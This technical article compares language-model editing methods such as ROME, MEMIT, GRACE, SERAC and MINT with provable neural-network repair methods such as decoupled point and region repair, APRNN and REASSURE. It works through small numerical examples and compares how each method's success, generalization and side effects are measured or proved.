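# Language Model Editing as Unverified Network Repair: ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and SERAC Compared with Provable Repair

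## Editing a language model and repairing a network: the shared problem

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its developers set the network's weights by training it on a large body of writing, and they usually release the result as a finished product. The weights implicitly store whatever the model can reproduce about the world. Some of this information was wrong from the start, and some goes out of date. Retraining from the beginning is thorough but expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts one training run of the LLaMA model at 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and more than 2.4 million dollars. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on the corrections alone, costs much less but tends to make the network lose other knowledge.

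Researchers have sought a more exact remedy in two ways. Model editing, or knowledge editing, has developed mostly around language models. An edit changes a trained model's behaviour on chosen inputs without retraining. Provable repair has dealt mainly with image classifiers and small control networks, such as those that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. A provable repair is a change to a network that comes with a proof that the network now meets a stated specification, which is a set of inputs and the outputs allowed on them.

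The two fields have nearly the same goals. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, say a repair should correct the network's mistakes, generalize to similar inputs, leave outputs for dissimilar inputs unchanged and run efficiently. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, give four matching properties for edits. Papers in the two fields also occasionally cite each other. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, include an earlier paper by Sotoudeh and Thakur in their list of work on model editing. Sotoudeh and Thakur take their fine-tuning baseline from a 2020 paper by Sinitsin and co-authors, which Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues credit with introducing knowledge editing.

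### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that represents token $i$ after layer $l$ is its hidden state, $h_i^{(l)}$, and each layer updates it by adding two contributions:

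$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. The term $m$ comes from the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by one more matrix and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the hidden state at "of" should give "Paris" the highest probability. To write longer text, the model appends a token and runs again.

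The feed-forward block matters most for editing. In simplified notation it has two steps:

$$k = \sigma(W_{in}\,\gamma(h)), \qquad m = W_{out}\,k$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the incoming vector, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate vector $k$ typically has four times as many entries as the hidden state.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this block as a memory in which each row of the first matrix, a key, detects a pattern in the text so far, and the matching vector in the second matrix, a value, holds what to add when the pattern appears. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one pattern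 for every key. The evidence for the values is weaker. In the lower ten layers, the token that a value favoured almost never matched the token that followed the key's strongest trigger. In the upper layers, the two matched in at most about 3.5% of cases, which is still far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the memory view as one interpretation of the block.

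*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) takes a coarser view, treating the whole matrix $W_{out}$ as a single associative memory. The vector $k$ is the key, and multiplying it by the matrix retrieves a value. Editing methods still use both terms. A key is the hidden state, or a vector computed from it such as $k$, that identifies an edit. A value is the vector that the edit puts in place of the layer's output.

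A memory of this kind is hard to change in one place only, because all prompts go through the same matrix. Suppose an editor adds to $W_{out}$ the simplest possible change, a matrix $u w^\top$ built from two vectors $u$ and $w$. The block's output for any key $k$ then shifts by $u\,(w \cdot k)$, so the edit affects every prompt whose key is not exactly perpendicular to $w$.

### One edit and four prompts

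An edit might change the model's answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" from Paris to Rome. The new fact is deliberately false so that the effect of the edit can't be mistaken for something already in the model's weights. Editors usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and this edit replaces the object Paris with Rome.

One prompt is not enough to judge the result. A paraphrase, such as "Which city is home to the Eiffel Tower?", should also produce Rome. The prompt "The Louvre is in the city of" should still produce Paris. The model should also place the Eiffel Tower in Italy, since that follows from its being in Rome.

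The definitions differ in how they treat the implied fact. Mitchell and colleagues place such consequences within the scope of an edit, so an edit that makes Boris Johnson the prime minister of the UK should also change the answer to a question about which country he leads. Under the formal definitions in the survey by Mazzia and colleagues, generality requires the edited answer itself on every input in a neighbourhood of equivalent inputs, and locality requires the old answer on inputs outside it. The model must therefore answer the question about the tower's country with "Rome" if the question falls inside the neighbourhood and "France" if it falls outside, but never "Italy". Their formula for measuring generalization is more lenient, since it lets each neighbouring input have its own correct answer.

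Four editors recur throughout the comparison with provable repair:

- ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced, rewrites one weight matrix in one feed-forward block so that the subject's key retrieves a new value. It makes one edit at a time, and its inventors meant it as a tool for studying how models store facts.
- MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, rewrites the matching matrices in several consecutive layers and inserts many facts in one batch. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the desired answer ranked first for 96.7% of the edited prompts.
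- GRACE, from Hartvigsen and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and keeps a codebook of keys, each with a value and a deferral radius. When a hidden state falls within the radius of its nearest key, the stored value replaces the layer's output.
- SERAC, from Mitchell and colleagues, also leaves the model untouched and keeps the edits themselves in a separate memory. A trained classifier estimates whether a new prompt falls within the scope of a stored edit, and if so a second, smaller model produces the answer.

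### Two vocabularies for the same requirements

The repair and editing papers use different words for overlapping ideas, and sometimes the same word for different measurements. The table lists their terms alongside the Eiffel Tower case.

| Requirement | Eiffel Tower case | Provable repair | ROME and MEMIT | SERAC | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fix takes effect | Edited prompt gives Rome | Efficacy | Efficacy | Edit success | Edit success |
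| Generalization | Paraphrase gives Rome | Generalization | Paraphrase score | Part of edit success | No separate main metric |
| Locality | The Louvre stays in Paris | Locality, measured as drawdown | Specificity, or neighbourhood score | Drawdown | Test retention rate |
| Implied facts | The tower's country becomes Italy | Covered only if someone writes it into the specification | No separate score | Part of edit success on the harder test set | No separate main metric |
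| Earlier edits persist | Rome survives an edit to another landmark | All points belong to one specification | Efficacy after the whole batch (MEMIT) | Edit success after the whole batch | Edit retention rate |

The survey adds further synonyms: reliability for efficacy, and generality for generalization.

Most of the numbers come from two datasets. The older, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), is a collection of factual questions from 2017. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 10,000 of its records, each with one factual statement, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact. An edit succeeds if the desired answer becomes the model's most probable one.

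They then built CounterFact, which holds 21,919 deliberately false statements of the Eiffel Tower kind. Each record has two paraphrase prompts and ten neighbourhood prompts, which ask about nearby subjects for which the old answer is still true, such as the Louvre for an edit about the Eiffel Tower. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one, $P[o^*] > P[o^c]$. The paraphrase score makes the same comparison on the rephrased prompts, and the neighbourhood score counts the neighbours for which the old object is still more probable than the new one.

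These comparisons are loose because they check only which of two words is more probable. Rome can become more probable than Paris and still rank below a third word. An edit would get a full pass on the neighbourhood score even if it cut the probability of Paris for the Louvre from 0.9 to 0.5 and raised that of Rome to 0.4. CounterFact therefore also measures how repetitive the generated text becomes and how well it fits the new fact, and its magnitude scores record the average gap between the two probabilities.

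Drawdown, the loss of performance on inputs the model handled correctly before, has at least three formulas. Sotoudeh and Thakur subtract the accuracy after the repair from the accuracy before it. Mazzia and colleagues report the fraction of the original accuracy that was lost. Mitchell and colleagues count how often the edited model's output differs from the original model's on prompts outside the edit's scope, whether or not the original output was right. If a model answers 80 of 100 test prompts correctly before an edit and 76 after, the first formula gives 4 percentage points and the second gives 5%. The third gives at least 4% and possibly much more, since it also counts changes to answers that were already wrong. GRACE's test retention rate is the accuracy after editing on the model's original test data, so it means little without the accuracy before editing.

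### What "unverified" means

All these scores are averages over chosen prompts, and the choice can change the conclusion. In the ROME paper, ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) looks harmless on zsRE, where accuracy on unrelated facts is 23.2%, against 24.2% for the unedited model. On CounterFact, fine-tuning the same model lowers the neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues correctly conclude that zsRE is a poor test for damage. Its unrelated facts come from a huge pool, while an edit is most likely to unintentionally affect related subjects.

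Mitchell and colleagues found something similar when they kept the same edits but used harder test prompts. The new set adds implied facts and true-or-false questions, and its out-of-scope prompts closely resemble the edited one. Edit success for fine-tuning fell from 0.57 to 0.32, and drawdown rose from 0.05 to 0.11.

The sample for a single edit is very small. If all ten neighbourhood prompts for the Eiffel Tower pass, and they are a random sample of all such prompts, the edit could still be spoiling about a quarter of the full set at 95% confidence (0.74 to the tenth power is roughly 0.05). Averages over thousands of records are far more precise, but they describe the editor's typical edit, not the particular edit a user has just made.

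"Unverified" refers to the prompts that nobody has run on the edited model. If the concern is a fixed list of twenty prompts, running the edited model on all twenty and reading the answers is a conclusive check, as long as nobody changes the model afterwards. The survey defines generality and locality "for all" inputs in a set but measures them only on the members that are in the test data.

Provable repair can close this gap for some sets of inputs. In one experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a classifier of handwritten digits that did badly on images with added fog. They required the correct label on every image along the straight line between a clean digit and its foggy version, and the proof covers all of the infinitely many images on that line. Fine-tuning on a finite sample of points from the same lines usually got every sampled point right but gave no guarantee about the points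 in between.

Even here, the proof covers only part of what one wants from a repair. In the run that repaired the network's last layer against 100 such lines, accuracy on 10,000 other foggy images rose from 19.5% to 65.5%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 5.9 points. Both figures were measured on test sets, as paraphrase and neighbourhood scores are. A single method can therefore have some properties that are proved and others that are only measured. Language adds another difficulty, because nobody has a formula for the set of all sentences that ask where the Eiffel Tower is, as there is for a line between two images.

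Software-engineering researchers also use the word "repair" for work on language models that write code, without offering any proof. In *Neuron Patching*, Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023) present MINT, a method that corrects one wrongly predicted token at a time. It scores the neurons in the feed-forward blocks by how much they contribute to the wrong token, computes an adjustment towards the right one, and patches neurons until the right token ranks first. If that takes more patches than a preset limit allows, MINT restores the original weights. MINT checks the model's output on the prompt being corrected after each patch. For other prompts, Gu and colleagues measure generalization and specificity on a benchmark they built themselves, which is the only support for their statement that MINT works "without causing side effects".

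Its successor STAR, introduced in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), updates several neurons together and can treat several failures at once. The paper describes language-model repair as a family of methods that "guarantee solving model failures", but soon afterwards concedes that earlier methods of this kind, including MINT, do not guarantee this. It uses "guarantee" loosely in both places. Gu and colleagues discuss neural-network repair but set it aside because its methods mainly address older recurrent and convolutional networks, whose structure and scale differ too much from those of language models. They also accept that changing any parameter will inevitably affect the model's existing abilities and any earlier repairs, and that it is hard to know which parameters to change.

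## What makes a repair provable

A proof about a repaired network needs an exact statement to prove, which the specification supplies. For each input, it gives the allowed outputs as a set of linear inequalities. Sotoudeh and Thakur write the condition for an input $x$ as $A^x N'(x) \le b^x$, where $N'$ is the repaired network and $A^x$ and $b^x$ hold the coefficients. "The network must label this image a fox squirrel" becomes one inequality for each other class, requiring that class's score to be no higher than the fox squirrel's. "The next token must be Rome" likewise becomes one inequality for every other token in the vocabulary. A specification can instead require consistent outputs across a set of related inputs without naming a correct answer, as in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026).

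Point repair covers a finite list of inputs, while region repair covers every input in a continuous region, like the lines between clean and foggy digits described earlier. The region is usually a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a line segment, polygon or box.

Three further terms describe what a repair method promises:

- **Soundness.** Whatever repair the method returns satisfies the specification. A sound method may still give up, and one that always gave up would be sound and useless.
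- **Completeness.** The method finds a repair whenever one exists. This depends on which networks count as candidates, for example only those that differ from the original in one layer.
- **Minimality.** No other candidate repair makes a smaller change.

A "smaller" repair can mean a smaller change in the network's weights or in its outputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur minimise the change in the weights. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, minimise the largest change in output over the inputs, and they argue that a small change in weights can be a poor proxy for a small change in output.

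### Why one weight does two jobs

Sotoudeh and Thakur explain their method on a network that takes one number $x$ between -1 and 2 and returns one number $y$. It has three hidden units, each followed by a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. One unit is active only when $x$ is negative and plays no part below. For other inputs the network computes

$$y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

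Between 0 and 1, only the first of these terms is active, so $y = -x$. Between 1 and 2, both are active, and $y$ stays at -1. Each interval is a linear region, a set of inputs for which the same units are active and the network is a single linear function.

The network returns -0.5 for the input 0.5 and -1 for the input 1.5. The specification requires an output in [-1, -0.8] for the first input and in [-0.2, 0] for the second.

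Suppose an engineer changes the weight on $x$ in the last term from 1 to 2, so that the term becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$. The line on the right now slopes upwards, as $y = x - 1$. The term also becomes active at 0.5 instead of 1, which moves the boundary between the two regions and changes the output at 0.75 from -0.75 to -0.25. Sotoudeh and Thakur use the term "coupling" for this effect of one weight on both the line and the boundary.

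Coupling makes an exact repair hard to compute. If the input stays at 0.5 and the weight $w$ varies, the output is $-0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5w - 1)$, which is constant until $w$ reaches 2 and then rises. A larger network has many such thresholds for every input in the specification, and an exact solver may have to consider which units are active for each input. The problem is NP-hard even for a single layer of a ReLU network, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier exact method could repair only three points of an aircraft collision-avoidance network in a few days.

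### Splitting activations from values

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* uses a decoupled network, which holds two copies of the original. The activation channel runs as usual, but only to record which units are active. The value channel computes the output, switching each of its units on or off according to that record. When both channels have the same weights, the decoupled network gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

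A repair then changes weights only in the value channel. The activation channel stays the same, so the boundaries of the linear regions cannot move.

In the example, let $\Delta_2$ be the change to the weight on $x$ in the first term, $\Delta_3$ the change to the weight on $x$ in the second, and $\Delta_4$ the change to the constant -1. (The paper reserves $\Delta_1$ for the inactive unit.) The outputs become

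$$N'(0.5) = -0.5(1 + \Delta_2) = -0.5 - 0.5\Delta_2$$

$$N'(1.5) = -1.5(1 + \Delta_2) + 1.5(1 + \Delta_3) + (-1 + \Delta_4) = -1 - 1.5\Delta_2 + 1.5\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$$

Each unknown now has a fixed coefficient, as it does when repairing any single layer of a decoupled network. In general, $N'(x) = N(x) + J^x\Delta$, where the matrix $J^x$ contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight in the layer. This formula is exact for changes of any size in a decoupled network, but in an ordinary network it is only an approximation for small changes. If the repair changed two layers at once, unknowns from one would multiply unknowns from the other and the formula would fail.

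The specification therefore becomes a list of linear inequalities in $\Delta$. Finding the smallest $\Delta$ that satisfies them is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that solvers can handle in polynomial time. This one is small enough to solve by hand:

1. The requirement at 0.5 is $-1 \le -0.5 - 0.5\Delta_2 \le -0.8$, so $\Delta_2$ must lie between 0.6 and 1. The smallest choice is 0.6.
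2. With $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, the requirement at 1.5 becomes $1.7 \le 1.5\Delta_3 + \Delta_4 \le 1.9$.
3. Setting $\Delta_3 = \Delta_4 = 0.68$ gives $2.5 \times 0.68 = 1.7$, which is just enough.

The repaired network returns -0.8 and -0.2. Both values lie on the boundary of what the specification allows, which is common for a minimal repair. In a classifier, that boundary is a tie between the right label and a wrong one, so adding a margin to the inequalities is sensible.

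Other solutions exist, and the best one depends on how change is measured. The paper gives the repair with the smallest total weight change. The other two rows below can be derived by hand from the same inequalities.

| What the repair minimises | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_4$ | Total weight change | Largest weight change | Largest output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight change | 0.6 | 1.13 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
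| Largest weight change | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.96 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Largest output change | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

No repair can bring the last column below 0.8, because the output at 1.5 has to rise from -1 to at least -0.2. The repair that reaches 0.8 has the largest total weight change of the three.

Fu and Li criticise decoupling because it can introduce jumps in the output of a continuous network. In the repair with $\Delta_3 = \Delta_4 = 0.68$, the last unit still becomes active at $x = 1$, but its value there is now 1.36 instead of 0, so the output jumps from -1.6 to -0.24 as $x$ crosses 1.

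For curved activation functions such as tanh, the value channel uses the tangent to the curve at the point the activation channel has reached. The formula stays exact, so point repair doesn't require a piecewise-linear network (one made up entirely of linear regions).

### What the solver's answer proves

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that if their point-repair algorithm returns a network, the network satisfies the specification and the change is the smallest possible for the chosen layer. They also prove that if the linear program has no solution, no change to that layer of the decoupled network can satisfy the specification. Fine-tuning cannot show that a repair is impossible, because after a failed run, another learning rate might still have worked.

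They tested this on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, using up to 752 photographs that image classifiers commonly get wrong. With all 752 photographs, the algorithm found a repair in seven of the ten layers they tried. It proved that no repair existed in two others and ran out of time on the remaining one.

The proof of impossibility covers only the chosen layer and only decoupled networks. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. The inputs 2.5, 3 and 3.5 lie in the same linear region, and the specification requires an output of at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3 and at most 0.5 at 3.5. No straight line can meet this specification, because its value at 3 is the average of its values at 2.5 and 3.5, which is at most 0.45. A decoupled repair keeps the three inputs in one region, so it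 fails whichever layer is edited, although an ordinary network that meets the specification exists.

Fu and Li mark the decoupled method as incomplete in their comparison, while Tao and colleagues call it complete for a single input and incomplete for several. The difference may come from the choice of layer. Changing the constants in the final layer can usually correct one input, whereas a fixed earlier layer may have no influence on the output for that input.

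### From points to regions

Region repair relies on the boundaries between linear regions staying fixed. Inside one region, the repaired network is a linear function, which maps a polytope to another polytope whose corners are images of the original corners. If the outputs at the corners are all within the allowed set, so are the outputs for every point between them. The algorithm therefore cuts the target region along these boundaries and applies point repair to the corners of the pieces, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points.

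Suppose the same small network must return a value between -0.8 and -0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. The boundary at 1 splits this interval in two, so the key points are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with 1 counted twice because the repaired network may jump there. At 1, the output is $-1 - \Delta_2$ on the left side of the boundary and $-1 - \Delta_2 + \Delta_3 + \Delta_4$ on the right. (The paper leaves out $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$ in the second expression, which doesn't affect its solution.) The requirements at 0.5 and on the left side of 1 together force $\Delta_2 = -0.2$. With the other changes at zero, the outputs at the four key points are -0.4, -0.8, -0.8 and -0.7. These all meet the requirement, which guarantees that every input in the interval does too.

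The argument fails if the activation function is curved, because the output can leave the allowed range between two key points even if it is within the range at both. It also fails for a full transformer, even one with ReLUs in its feed-forward blocks, because attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input.

Provable repair of piecewise-linear networks has practical limits too. The number of linear regions grows quickly with the dimension of the target region, and Sotoudeh and Thakur work only with lines and flat two-dimensional slices. The aircraft network takes five inputs, so they repaired ten randomly chosen slices of the region that its safety property covers. The property accepts either of two advisories, but a linear program cannot encode that choice. They instead required whichever advisory the original network scored higher at each key point, which is stricter than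 the property. The repair took 21.2 seconds, and the proof covers only those ten slices. Outside them, the evidence comes from samples. The repaired network was correct on 5,176 of 5,466 other inputs that had violated the property, and it stayed correct on all of a separate set of 5,466 sampled inputs that had been right before.

### Keeping the network's shape

A decoupled network differs in structure from the network its developers trained, and it needs software that can run two channels. APRNN, a method by Tao and colleagues, instead returns an ordinary network with the same layout as the original and new weights.

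Without a separate activation channel, the boundaries between linear regions can move again. APRNN controls this by adding inequalities to the linear program. For every input in the specification, they keep each ReLU in the state, active or inactive, that it has for a chosen reference input. The output is then linear in the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones.

For regions, the method first adjusts the weights so that each target region lies within a single linear region. Tao and colleagues show why this is needed with a network that must return a value between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the two end points leaves an output of 0.532 at 2, where the function bends. APRNN moves the bend to 3, the edge of the target region, so repairing the end points is then enough.

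The extra inequalities also rule out some valid repairs. If APRNN finds no solution, the user learns only that it failed with these settings. A different reference input may succeed, as it does in the three-input case above.

The method scales better than its predecessor in some respects. Tao and colleagues used it to repair the aircraft network in 102 seconds, so that the network provably meets all five applicable safety properties over the whole valid input space. The method also repaired 50 misclassified images in each of two image classifiers, with 60 million and 144 million parameters, where the decoupled method ran out of memory. However, the computation required depends on the number of corners, and a box that allows every pixel of a 784-pixel digit to vary has $2^{784}$ of them.

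### A finite list of prompts

Under these definitions, testing can prove that an edited language model meets its specification. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, so a list of prompts is a finite set of separate inputs. Suppose the specification lists 20 prompts with the allowed answers to each, and the model uses deterministic decoding, which always selects the most probable next token. Running the edited model once on each prompt then proves that the specification holds, provided every answer is allowed. This is a proof by exhaustion, and it requires no linear program and no knowledge of how the editor works.

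The proof applies only while the weights, the numerical precision and any text before the prompt, such as a system message, stay the same as in the check. If the model samples its answers at random, one correct answer proves little. But a tester can still read the probabilities and confirm from a single run that "Rome" has a probability of at least 0.9 after a given prompt.

A developer can make any editor sound for a finite list of prompts by applying the edit, running the list and rejecting the edited model if any answer is wrong. MINT, a neuron-patching method, already does this for the one prompt it corrects. Tao and colleagues class SERAC as a heuristic method with no guarantee of efficacy. That is fair before the edit is checked, but a passing check guarantees the edit for every prompt on the list. The check doesn't add completeness, since a rejected edit doesn't prove that no successful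 one exists.

In the SqueezeNet experiments, ordinary fine-tuning also reached 100% on the repair set at all four sizes. Point repair's linear program therefore improves on fine-tuning only by finding the smallest weight change and by being able to prove that a layer cannot be repaired.

Everything outside the list is unproved, including paraphrases, neighbouring subjects and the same prompts preceded by a different opening sentence. These sets are also finite, because every model has a maximum prompt length, but they are too large to run in full. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens.

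Point soundness also doesn't show whether a repair is local, because a point specification places no condition on inputs outside its list. For example, a specification might require only that the model answer "Rome" to the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". One sound repair destroys the model by replacing it with a program that answers "Rome" to everything. Another adds a lookup table that returns "Rome" for this exact prompt and leaves the model's other answers unchanged.

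Tao and colleagues tested a lookup table of this kind on image classifiers. It took less than a second to build, corrected every listed image and caused no drawdown, but it did not improve accuracy on similar images. A lookup table is also complete for any list without contradictions. Soundness, completeness and locality are therefore easy to achieve for a finite list if generalization doesn't matter, but generalization is the reason for using an editor.

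Repairs that do change weights vary widely in how much accuracy they lose on other inputs. Every successful SqueezeNet repair was provably correct on all 752 photographs and provably minimal for its layer, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.3 points for the best layer and 58.8 points for the worst. Tao and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used APRNN to repair a small digit classifier with GELU, the smooth activation function that most transformers use. The repair provably corrected 100 foggy digits, but accuracy on clean digits fell by 42.21 points.

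Researchers therefore have to measure locality separately. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) describes a layer-repair method that guarantees its constraints only for the repaired samples. Its evaluation also reports "introduced bugs", the share of test samples that were safe before the repair and faulty after it.

A developer can write some locality into the specification by listing inputs whose answers must not change. Sotoudeh and Thakur included a number of correctly handled inputs in their repair sets. For an edit about the Eiffel Tower, the list could include the Louvre prompt with the answer "Paris", and running the model would again show whether the requirement holds. Each entry protects one prompt. A guarantee for unlisted prompts would have to come from how the edit works, for example from a bound on which inputs it can affect. Fu and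 Li's method provides such a bound by adding a second network that affects only the repaired region and its immediate surroundings.

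## What a local patch network is

Fu and Li call their method REASSURE. The second network that it adds is a local patch network, and the original network keeps all its weights. REASSURE builds the patch in four steps:

1. Find the linear region that contains the faulty input.
2. Build a support network, which returns 1 throughout that region and drops to 0 just outside it.
3. Solve for an affine correction (a linear function plus a constant) that brings every output in the region within the specification.
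4. Use the support network as a gate on the correction, and add the result to the original network's output.

The method relies on the original network being piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are.

### The region around a faulty input

Fu and Li's running example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$$

The specification requires an output between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) the two units return 1.7 and 0.9, so the output is 2.6, which is too high.

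Both units are active at this input. The linear region $A$ therefore contains every input with $x_1 + 2x_2 \ge 1$ and $2x_1 \ge x_2$. It has four corners, at (0.2, 0.4), (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), and inside it the network computes $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 1$. In a larger network, each hidden unit contributes one inequality in the same way, and the region takes the general form

$$A = \{x : a_i \cdot x \le b_i \ \text{ for all } i \in I\}$$

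where $I$ numbers the inequalities.

A user may report a single faulty input, but REASSURE applies the specification to the whole region that contains it. The network's weights determine the shape of this region, so it may not include inputs that a person would consider similar.

### The support network

The support network tests each inequality with a ramp built from two ReLUs:

$$s(z, \gamma) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\gamma z + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\gamma z)$$

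The number $z$ is the margin by which an input satisfies an inequality. The ramp returns 1 if $z$ is zero or positive, returns 0 if $z$ is $-1/\gamma$ or lower, and rises in a straight line between the two. The slope parameter $\gamma$ sets how steep the ramp is. The support network then combines the ramps for all the inequalities:

$$g_A(x, \gamma) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \in I} s(b_i - a_i \cdot x,\ \gamma) - |I| + 1\Big)$$

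Inside the region every ramp returns 1, so the sum is $|I|$ and $g_A = 1$. If an input violates any inequality by $1/\gamma$ or more, the sum is at most $|I| - 1$ and $g_A = 0$. The gate is partly open in a thin strip around the region. Fu and Li accept this strip because without it the repaired network's output would jump at the region's edge, as a decoupled network's can.

### The affine correction

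The correction has the form $p(x) = cx + d$. REASSURE chooses $c$ and $d$ to keep the largest correction as small as possible:

$$\min_{c,d}\ \max_{x \in A} |p(x)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) + p(x) \in \Phi_{out} \ \text{ for all } x \in A$$

Here $\Phi_{out}$ is the set of allowed outputs. Both $f$ and $p$ are affine on $A$, so checking the corners is again enough, and the problem is a linear program.

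For the example, Fu and Li print the correction $-\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$. Checking it at the corners shows that it fails at one of them:

| Corner | Original output | With the printed correction | With $0.5 - 0.5x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | -0.3 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

The error affects only the worked example, not the method. The correction in the last column meets the bounds at all four corners. With it, the output inside the region is $2.5x_1 - 0.5$, which rises from 0 at $x_1 = 0.2$ to 2 at $x_1 = 1$. The correction is also as small as possible, because the output at (1, 1) has to fall by at least 1 and no output in the region changes by more than that. The output at the reported fault, (0.9, 0.9), is now 1.75.

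For a single region and a single specification, this linear program always has a solution, because the correction can cancel $f$ entirely and replace it with any constant the specification allows.

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) criticises REASSURE and its predecessors for depending on corners, which are too numerous in high dimensions. Fu and Li describe a version of the linear program that does not require listing corners and works for common cases such as classification.

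### Joining the gate to the correction

Multiplying the correction by the gate would be the obvious way to combine them, but a product of two varying quantities is not piecewise linear. REASSURE uses two more ReLUs instead:

$$h_A(x, \gamma) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(p(x) + K g_A(x,\gamma) - K\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-p(x) + K g_A(x,\gamma) - K\big)$$

The constant $K$ is at least $|p(x)|$ for every valid input. Inside the region, $g_A = 1$, so the two $K$ terms cancel and the formula returns $p(x)$. Where $g_A = 0$, neither ReLU receives a positive number, so the formula returns 0. The repaired network is $\hat f(x) = f(x) + h_A(x, \gamma)$.

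The point (0.45, 0.92) lies just outside the example's region, since $2x_1 - x_2 = -0.02$. The network's original output there is 1.29, which is allowed. With $\gamma = 10$, the gate is still 0.8, and with $K = 1$ the patch lowers the output to 0.845. With $\gamma = 100$, the gate is closed and the output stays at 1.29.

If several regions are faulty, REASSURE does not simply add their patches, because two gates can be open at once near a shared border. It puts the regions in order, $A_1$ to $A_L$, and writes the combined patch as

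$$h = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big[\mathrm{ReLU}\big(p_l - p_{l-1} + K_l G_l - K_l\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-p_l + p_{l-1} + K_l G_l - K_l\big)\Big]$$

where $p_0 = 0$, $G_l$ is the largest gate value among regions $l$ to $L$, and $K_l$ bounds the difference between $p_l$ and $p_{l-1}$. For an input well inside the third region, the first three terms contribute $p_1$, $p_2 - p_1$ and $p_3 - p_2$. These add up to $p_3$, so the input receives its own region's correction and no other.

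### What Fu and Li prove

The paper has five theorems:

1. Soundness: the repaired network satisfies the specification.
2. Completeness: REASSURE always finds a repair.
3. Limited side effects: for a patch on region $A$, there is a positive number $\Gamma$ such that two statements hold for every $\gamma \ge \Gamma$. The repaired network equals the original on any linear region that does not touch $A$. A region that does touch $A$ and was correct before the repair stays correct.
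4. Minimality: take any ReLU network that satisfies the specification and is linear on $A$. For steep enough $\gamma$, its largest difference from the original network, over all valid inputs, is at least as large as the patch's.
5. Efficiency: the running time is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of faulty regions.

A corollary of the third theorem covers later repairs. A patch for a new faulty region does not make a previously patched region incorrect.

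The third and fourth theorems hold only if the slope $\gamma$ is steep enough. Fu and Li prove that a suitable $\Gamma$ exists but leave a formula for it to future work, so a developer who sets $\gamma$ to 100 has no direct way to tell whether the theorems apply to the resulting network. An extremely large $\gamma$ can also fail. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to a number above about 16.8 million has no effect, so if the ramp is computed exactly as written, its two terms cancel and the gate closes inside the region it should cover.

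Soundness and completeness also depend on what the user asks for. Tao and colleagues describe three cases in which REASSURE returns a network that violates the requested behaviour:

- Two faulty points lie in the same linear region and no single affine function suits both. The tool doesn't detect the conflict and returns an incorrect network.
- Two target regions with different specifications overlap the same linear region. REASSURE then adds two overlapping patches.
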